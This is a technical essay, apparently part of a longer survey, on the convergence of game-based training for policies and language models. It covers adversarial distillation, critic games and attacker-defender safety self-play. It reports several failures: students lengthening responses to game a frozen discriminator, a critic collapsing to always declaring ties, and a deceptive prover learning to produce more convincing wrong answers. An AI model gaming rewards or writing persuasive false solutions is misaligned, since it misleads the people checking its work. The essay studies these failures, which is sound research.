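Plain gradient training changes the softmax score of action a by η π(a)(q(a) − average q). The score of an action with probability 0.001 therefore changes by only η/1,000 times the action's advantage over the average. Magnetic mirror descent adds ηq(a) without the factor π(a), which removes one of the two factors of the Jacobian that slow plain training.

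For a matrix game whose largest payoff is L in absolute value, Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players update simultaneously with η at most α/L², the KL-type distance to the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step. With L = 1 and the largest allowed η, a 2.7-fold reduction takes about 100 steps for α = 0.1 and 10,000 for α = 0.01. Reducing the bound on the bias tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many steps.

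The theorem also covers sequential games with hidden information, such as poker, if the players update sequence probabilities and use a "dilated" entropy. This weights the entropy at each decision by the player's own probability of getting there. Reinforcement learning normally updates the action probabilities at each decision separately. Sokota and colleagues tested this version on four small games and it converged, but they had no proof. To reach a Nash equilibrium of the original game, they lowered α over time or let the magnet follow the policy. Both approaches were competitive with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard tabular method for solving poker-like games, but an improved form of CFR, called CFR+, did best.

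Later proofs closed part of the gap. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method gets close to a regularized equilibrium in such games, though only for the best iterate. For Markov games among a network of players, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) bounds the harm from errors in the action values. The bound grows like the squared error divided by the strength of the entropy term, so weak regularization also makes training more sensitive to these errors.

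None of these theorems covers a network whose weights affect many decisions at once. In a first test with networks, Sokota and colleagues added the KL term to PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They trained it for 10 million steps on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex, two board games in which players cannot see each other's moves. A second network, trained to exploit the trained policy, won less against it than against standard PPO or an older method based on best replies.

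When actions are continuous, it again matters which distributions a network can represent. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) includes a test game whose equilibrium puts probability 0.3 on the action −1 and 0.7 on the action 1. A single normal distribution cannot approximate this, which is a reason to let the network output a mixture of several.

### Learning from preferences

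*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same ideas to language models. The usual method trains a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model to maximize that score. The paper instead trains a preference model, which estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person prefers response y to response y′. Two policies then play a game in which each policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred to the other's. This payoff is linear in each policy's distribution over responses.

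The two approaches can lead to different policies when preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, people fall into three groups with different preferences. Overall, most people prefer the second response to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model ranks the first response highest, and training produces only that response. The equilibrium gives each response a probability near 1/3 and changes only slightly when the groups change in size.

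They add KL regularization toward the initial model, which makes the equilibrium unique, and propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. It resembles magnetic mirror descent, but the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηα) π₀(y)^(ηα)

The new policy multiplies π_mix(y) by e^(η P(y ≻ π_mix)), where P(y ≻ π_mix) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the mixture. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the last iterate is at most

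8 / (α²(T + 1))

after T steps. For α = 0.1, about 80,000 steps bring it below 0.01. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, but the algorithm needs a table with an entry for each. With 50,000 possible words or word pieces and responses of 100 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses.

The version for networks, Nash-MD-PG, therefore samples a response from each policy and takes a gradient step on the weights, and the theorem no longer applies. Munos and colleagues used it to train a model to summarize texts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. The best version, which gave the initial model a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, won 60% of comparisons with the usual reward-based method and 59% with self-play against the current policy. Training only against the initial model won 15% of comparisons with the reward-based method.

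Munos and colleagues say that they did not tune the methods enough to establish which is best. They also measured wins against a fixed set of models and did not train a new opponent to find weaknesses. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the mixture helps, but doesn't show how close the network came to an equilibrium.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) brings the theory closer to this setting by analysing parametrized policies instead of tabular ones. It proves that the last iterate of simple self-play converges with high probability, but its analysis suggests that the method may be unstable. To address this, the paper proposes a proximal method that keeps each new policy near an earlier one, and tests a practical version on language models.

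### Seven thousand training runs

Better evidence on networks comes from games where one can compute the best opponent exactly. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, built a test from five such games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Dark Hex. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, the situations a player can tell apart. They measure exploitability, which is half the duality gap. In the four board games, a policy with exploitability 1 loses every game to its best opponent.

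The sequence form makes the measurement feasible. If one player's sequence probabilities are fixed, the payoff is linear in the other player's, and a single pass through the decisions finds the best reply. This took about 30 to 90 seconds, whereas the standard software ran out of memory.

They compared three policy gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG and magnetic mirror descent) with four methods designed for games. PSRO repeatedly trains a best reply to a mixture of earlier policies, NFSP and ESCHER adapt older tabular methods that provably converge, and R-NaD uses regularization. They ran each of the seven algorithms with 50 random settings per game, three times per setting, for 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings for each algorithm and game 10 more times, for another 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

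None of the four specialized methods outperformed the three policy gradient methods, which performed about equally. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some cases, but ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO usually performed poorly. On Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, even the best tenth of its settings had an exploitability near 0.79, and half had 0.99 or more.

Strong regularization was important. The entropy coefficients with the best average results were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in common software packages are between 0 and 0.01. This agrees with the theory, in which weak curvature lets the players circle. Weak regularization may also explain why PPO looked so bad in earlier comparisons. But regularization can't fully explain PPO's good results here, because R-NaD is also regularized and usually did worse.

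Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one method from each older family, and that other settings or longer training might change the ranking. The policies are also far from equilibrium. In a check of their code, magnetic mirror descent reached an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The estimate comes from training an opponent against the policy, so it can only underestimate the true figure. A version of CFR that stores every decision in a table reached 0.0004 on the same game.

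The results also do not support the width theorem. Every algorithm used three hidden layers of 512 units, with about half a million weights between them. The network must produce probabilities for millions of information states, far more than it has weights, so σ_min is zero if all those probabilities count as outputs. Policy gradients still reduced exploitability, perhaps because a good policy needs only a small part of the output space. Rudolph and colleagues never varied the width, so their runs cannot show whether larger networks would get closer to equilibrium.

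## Adversarial training of language models: which assumptions hold

A language model is also a policy. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Researchers now train such models against each other, or against a second model that learns to judge their responses. The width theorem of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis covers only two-layer networks (those with one hidden layer), but we can still check whether its other assumptions hold in these games.

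### Three games

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text, the student cannot copy its probabilities. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, turn the task into a game by adding a discriminator, which gives each response y a score r(y). For a teacher response y_T and a student response y_S to the same prompt, the loss is the average of

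log(1 + e^(r(y_S) − r(y_T)))

The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the teacher's responses higher, and the student raises it by writing responses that score well. The student learns with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples eight responses per prompt and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely.

Both models first train for a warm-up epoch, in which the student imitates text from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and then for two adversarial epochs, about 1,600 steps. GPT-4o graded the students' answers against its own on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The score of a student with 7 billion weights rose from 48.7 to 50.8, compared with 49.2 for imitation alone. When Chi and colleagues trained the discriminator in advance and froze it, the student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps, because longer responses scored well with the discriminator.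 When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such failure over thousands of steps.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses example answers and a similar game to teach a model to reason. In its method, RARO, one model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it is given its own answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 54.4% accuracy with RARO, compared with 40.7% for supervised training on the expert answers and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker.

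RARO's stability depended on several additions, including a buffer of all past answers that supplied half of the critic's examples. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output a tie every time. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy cycling through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. Even with the buffer, both the policy's and the critic's rewards oscillated on the poetry-writing task, although the poems improved overall.

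The third game, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is about safety. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites prompts, and a defender, which answers them. A separate, fixed model checks whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker wins and the defender loses if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. In the training curves, the defender does badly at first and then improves steadily while the attacker's success declines.

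An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The theory predicts this difference, because a single best reply is enough against a fixed opponent, while an equilibrium often requires a mixture of tactics.

### Stable, but not at equilibrium

If a student reproduced its teacher's distribution exactly, no discriminator could identify the teacher's response more than half the time on new samples. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, measured this accuracy before each of 748 updates. It averaged 89% with the original method, so the student's responses stayed easy to recognize for most of the run. It fell below 50% six times, which means the student had temporarily moved to responses that the discriminator misjudged.

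Response lengths also support this. On the main test set of Chi and colleagues, the teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens and those of the largest student averaged 439. A discriminator could tell the two apart using that difference alone. Yet the same student scored 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7, so its grade doesn't measure how closely it matches the teacher. Chi and colleagues also used the grade to choose which checkpoint to report, among those with acceptable response lengths. This is sensible for making a useful model, but it hides some of the instability.

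For the safety game, testing the defender against independent attackers is a rough version of the exploitability test used for board games. An automated attack that plans over several turns succeeded 66% of the time against the defender with 14 billion weights, down from 76% before training, and 80% of the time against the one with 7 billion, down from 88%. Self-play made the models safer, but a new opponent could still beat them in most attempts.

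### Convexity over whole responses

The games have hidden convexity if a player's output is the probability of each whole response rather than of each token. This is the sequence form again, which requires perfect recall. A language model meets that requirement because it conditions each token on all the tokens it has already generated. The distillation loss is then linear in the student's probabilities and convex in the discriminator's scores. In the safety game, the judge's average reward is linear in the attacker's distribution over prompts and in the defender's distributions over responses.

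At the equilibrium of the distillation game, the student has the teacher's distribution, the discriminator gives every response the same score, and the loss is log 2. Away from it, Ma and colleagues show that the discriminator's best score is

r(y) = log(p_T(y) / p_S(y)) + constant

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher gives two possible responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student has them reversed, the best scores differ by log 16, or 2.77.

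None of the three games is exactly zero-sum. In distillation, the student's reward is r(y_S) rather than the full loss, which does not change the equilibrium but does change the size of the gradients. In RARO, the two rewards add up to 1 when the critic picks an answer, but typically to 1.15 for a tie (0.6 for the policy and 0.55 for the critic). The safety game adds rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the intent of the original prompt.

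Hidden strong convexity is a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues derive the curvature of the distillation loss in the scores. If only the score of one response y changes, their formula implies a curvature of at most

(p_T(y) + p_S(y)) / 4

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and at least one of them must have a curvature below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The curvature also shrinks as the discriminator becomes more confident. For a single comparison, it falls from 0.25 when the two scores are equal to 0.00005 when they differ by 10.

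For the student, the curvature can come from a KL penalty toward its starting distribution, with modulus β however many responses there are. But Chi, Ma and Cai and their colleagues all use β = 0.001. At that strength and with rewards of at most 1, the bound for magnetic mirror descent allows about a million steps for a 2.7-fold reduction in the distance to equilibrium, and the distillation runs have about 1,600. A weak penalty does have the advantage that it hardly moves the solution. If we combine it with the formula for the best score, the student's equilibrium distribution is proportional to

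p_T(y)^(1/(1+β)) × p₀(y)^(β/(1+β))

where p₀ is the starting distribution. With β = 0.001 the teacher's exponent is 0.999.

### More responses than weights

The Jacobian of a student with 14 billion weights has rank at most 14 billion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 2.5 billion possible two-token responses and 125 trillion possible three-token responses. So if every response counts as an output, the Jacobian can't have the full row rank that the two-layer theorem needs once responses are longer than two tokens. Chi and colleagues allow responses of up to 1,536 tokens. A larger model doesn't help much, because each additional token multiplies the number of responses by 50,000.

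Even where the rank is sufficient, σ_min would be tiny. A small change in the weights changes a response's probability by

p(y) × (change in log p(y))

so the row of the Jacobian for y contains the factor p(y). This is the saturated sigmoid on a much larger scale. If a response has 300 tokens and the model gives each a probability of ½, then p(y) is about 10⁻⁹⁰, and σ_min can be no larger than the length of that row. The curvature of the KL penalty, β/p(y), is large for rare responses, but the PL modulus involves the square of the row's length. The product is still proportional to p(y).

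That example describes an ordinary response, which training can evidently influence. Policy gradients raise the log-probability of the sampled responses, and other responses with similar features become more likely too. The total probability of a large class, such as all responses that end in the correct answer, therefore changes noticeably even if no single response's probability does.

### Counting only what training samples

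The assumptions may only need to hold for the responses that appear in training. In the distillation runs, the student writes eight responses to each of 200,000 prompts in each of two epochs, for a total of 3.2 million, and the teacher adds 200,000. A discriminator with 3 billion weights has almost 900 weights per response, so it could have full rank on all of them. The loss also has more curvature in each score difference, about 0.001 in a batch of 256 comparisons when the scores are equal, instead of less than 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

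The width theorem still requires far more hidden units. If we treat the discriminator as a two-layer network with 4,000-dimensional inputs, n³/d is about 10¹⁶.

More width also cannot give the sampled game a saddle point if the discriminator can set the score of every sampled response freely and no student response is identical to a teacher response. The discriminator can then keep lowering the loss by raising the teacher's scores and lowering the student's, so the loss approaches zero but has no minimum. Full rank on the samples means the discriminator can memorize them, but it is useful as a reward only because it scores new responses by features they share with old ones.

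At an equilibrium among sampled responses, the student can't gain by switching to another sampled response, but it might still gain by switching to one that was never sampled. A type of response with probability one in a billion has about a 0.3% chance of appearing among 3.2 million samples. This matters a great deal in a safety game because attackers look for such rare cases.

When training lowers the probability of a sampled response, some other responses must become more likely, but the samples do not determine which ones. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), in which one model plays both attacker and defender in a word game, found that updates on responses with below-average rewards could destabilize training and damage the model's general language ability.

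A more promising choice of outputs, between all responses and only the sampled ones, is a set of feature averages. Suppose the discriminator's score is always a weighted sum of features of the response, r(y) = a · ψ(y). The student then affects the game only through the average of each feature, as in the GAN theorem of Balaji and colleagues. A few thousand features give a few thousand outputs per prompt, and a Jacobian with that many rows can have full rank. The loss stays convex in a. Replacing the logistic loss with the difference of the scores, as the WGAN does, makes it linear in the feature averages too. At equilibrium, the student is then guaranteed only to match the teacher's averages of those features. If the features change as the discriminator trains, the outputs of the game also change.

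The convergence proof uses ‖Jᵀg‖ ≥ σ_min‖g‖ for every possible g, but only one g arises at each training step, so one could test the weaker condition that the inequality holds for that g. The ratio ‖Jᵀg‖/‖g‖ compares the size of the gradient with respect to the discriminator's weights to the size of the gradient with respect to its scores on the batch, and both gradients are available during ordinary training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call it impractical to compute σ_min at every iteration, whereas this ratio would take almost no extra computation. If it fell toward zero while g stayed large, that would be a sign of the rank collapse they warn about. The papers on these language-model games report rewards, accuracies and response lengths, but not this ratio.

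### Alternation, old responses and shared weights

The two-layer theorem requires AltGDA, but the language-model games differ in how the players take turns:

| Game | How the two players' slopes are taken | Weights | Divides advantages by their spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Student first, but both use responses from the old student | Separate | Yes, within each group of responses |
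| Ma and colleagues | Discriminator first, then the student with the new scores | Separate | Yes, within each group of responses |
| Cai and colleagues | Both roles in one mixed batch | Shared | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Both roles in one combined loss | Shared | Yes, separately for each role |

Only Ma and colleagues' version alternates in the theorem's sense. In Chi and colleagues' procedure, the discriminator moves second but learns from responses the student wrote before the student's update, so the effect is the same as if both moved at once. RARO has the nearest equivalent to the theorem's slow first player. It weights the critic's part of the loss eight times as heavily as the policy's on mathematics problems, but weights the two equally on Countdown.

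Another difference arises when the student divides its scores by their standard deviation. In a gradient method, the steps shrink near the solution because the gradient does. With this division, a discriminator that barely distinguishes the responses produces steps as large as one that separates them sharply. The same problem occurs if we minimize x²/2 with steps of fixed length 0.1. Starting from x = 0.03, the iterates alternate between −0.07 and 0.03 forever. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which Cai and colleagues use, rescale steps in a similar way. All of these methods also estimate gradients from random samples and clip large updates, while the theorem assumes exact gradient steps.

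To address instability, Ma and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, about 16 steps' worth. The student still learns only from new responses. In one run, the pool reduced the standard deviation of discriminator accuracy from 0.087 to 0.068 and the number of dips below 50% from six to one. The pool also improved the grade in all 24 combinations of two student models, three graders and four test sets, by 1 to 2 points on average. These combinations share students and prompts, so the 24 results are not independent.

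A pool of responses represents a mixture of past policies, a kind of average that is hard to obtain from networks' weights. It also leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because a student that has stopped changing fills the pool with its current responses. In the example with a gap of 2.77, a pool with equal shares of the two responses reduces the gap to 2.01, so the reward is less extreme.

But the theory of smooth games suggests that a pool of old responses could destabilize training, because it adds delay. On xy, AltGDA follows closed orbits. Simultaneous GDA differs only in that the second player sees an x that is one step old, and this is enough to make it spiral outward. The pool helps anyway, which suggests that noise or forgetting is the larger problem in practice. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias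 it adds, but they do not measure either quantity.

Shared weights break the definition of a hidden game, in which each player's output depends only on its own weights. This turns out to be less serious than it looks. Let z contain the outputs of both roles, let g(z) contain both players' gradients with the sign reversed for the maximizing player, and let K be the tangent kernel of all the outputs together. Gradient training with small steps gives

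ż = −K g(z)

If K stays constant and has full rank, then

d/dt ½(z − z\*)ᵀK⁻¹(z − z\*) = −g(z) · (z − z\*)

In a strongly monotone game, the right side is negative except at the solution z\*, so the outputs converge, with or without shared weights. This argument also covers several outputs per player and equal speeds, where Mourrat's counterexample shows that the PL condition alone is not enough. The argument also requires that the outputs of the two roles can move independently. If a change that improves the attacker always changes the defender in a fixed way, K loses rank.

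The experiments don't show any harm from sharing weights. On mathematics problems, RARO scored 41.3% with shared weights and 39.4% with two separate models, each with an uncertainty of about 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalize the attacker's and defender's rewards separately so that one model could learn from both.

### The case for optimism

The convergence argument above needs a constant kernel, which lazy training provides. There is some evidence that fine-tuning can be lazy. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fixed kernel, computed at the pretrained weights, could describe how a language model learns a new task. It could on many of their 14 tasks, provided they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. These were classification tasks with small training sets and no opponent.

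The small learning rates in adversarial training also keep the weights near their starting values. With AdamW and the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that Cai and colleagues use, 1,000 steps move any single weight by roughly 0.001 at most. But billions of small, coordinated movements can change the outputs a lot, so this does not prove that K stays constant.

Lazy training would again make the loss almost convex in the weights for a discriminator, but not for a policy, because it makes the scores before the softmax nearly linear in the weights, while the game is linear in the probabilities after it. In the earlier sigmoid example, the score is exactly linear in the weight, but the kernel in q still shrinks toward zero as the output saturates. The kernel therefore stays roughly constant only while the probabilities change little. RARO raised accuracy on Countdown from 2% to 54%, which probably required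 large changes in the probabilities.

The theorem assumes Gaussian initial weights, but a language model starts from pretrained ones. The random-matrix argument that bounds σ_min therefore no longer applies, and no equally general argument replaces it. The theorem also needs a small initial potential, which pretraining followed by a warm-up can supply by bringing the student close to the teacher. In the experiments of Chi and colleagues, removing the student's warm-up lowered the grade of the 7-billion-weight model from 50.8 to 49.7. Removing the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below imitation without a game. They attribute both results to an imbalance between the two models.

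Results are mixed on whether more weights make these games easier. Giving a student with 3 billion weights a discriminator with 7 billion lowered the student's grade from 48.9 to 47.8. On mathematics, RARO's lead over the best method without an answer checker grew from 3.6 points at 1.5 billion weights to 8.2 at 7 billion. On Countdown, however, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.7% when the model grew from 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker also got worse, so the adversarial game was probably not the cause. Larger models also start with more knowledge, so it is hard to attribute their results to better conditioning.

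Low-rank adapters reduce overparameterization. They freeze a pretrained weight matrix W and train only a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and r = 16, this cuts the trainable weights from 16 million to 128,000 and lowers the maximum possible rank of J. The product BA can also create the kind of trap seen earlier with u = θ₁θ₂. The usual initialization, with B zero and A random, avoids the worst case because the outputs can still respond to changes in B.

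Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) proved in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima* that, if fine-tuning is lazy, a LoRA rank of about √N is enough to remove bad local minima, where N is the number of training examples. For 200,000 examples, the required rank is about 450, well above the ranks people normally use. The theorem is about minimizing one convex loss, so it might apply to a discriminator trained against a fixed student, but it does not cover a game. Liu and colleagues avoid the question of rank by training all the weights.

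Convergence proofs now exist for transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models, but only in simple cases. *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient descent fits the training data if the network's width grows with the square of the number of examples. For 200,000 examples, that means a width of 4 × 10¹⁰, before constants. The result answers one objection to the two-layer theorem, that attention might make such proofs impossible. However, it covers only a shallow network that minimizes a single loss, and does not address the min-max game or the softmax over responses.

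### An equilibrium of the wrong game

Liu and colleagues prove that if training did reach an equilibrium, the defender would be safe against every prompt. They assume that the judge gives a plain refusal a reward of zero. The defender could always refuse, so its average reward at the equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to a reward below zero, the attacker could gain by switching to it, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

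The proof gives a weaker guarantee for prompts that the attacker never uses at the equilibrium. For those, it shows only that the average reward is not negative. A defender can meet this condition and still give harmful answers. For example, if it gives a good answer worth 0.5 nine times out of ten and a harmful answer worth −1 otherwise, its average reward is 0.35.

"Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so an answer containing a kind of harm that the judge fails to detect can be part of the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues check for this by using other judges and fixed test labels, and most of the improvements remain. They also test general instruction-following, which the game's reward does not include. On this test, self-play alone lowered the win rate of the 14-billion-weight model from 37% to 21%. Mixing in ordinary supervised training restored it to 38%, but made the model somewhat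 easier to attack.

RARO can reach an equilibrium in which better answers don't raise the policy's reward. If the critic can identify the expert's answer at most 55% of the time, its best reply is to declare a tie, which pays 0.55. If it always declares a tie, the policy gets 0.6 whatever it writes. This is essentially what happened when Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning step. The critic declared a tie every time, and the policy stopped learning.

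A distillation game has the opposite problem, because its equilibrium is an exact copy of the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover writes correct solutions that the verifier should accept, and a deceptive prover writes wrong ones that should fool it. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at checking the deceptive prover's, so the same training also produced more convincing wrong answers.

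*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) changes what the players are rewarded for. Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can reduce its accuracy, so the paper keeps the solver fixed and trains a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. At the game's equilibria, the translator is faithful to the original solution. The paper reports stable training and solutions that look easier to follow, with no loss of accuracy, but leaves measuring this with human readers to future work.
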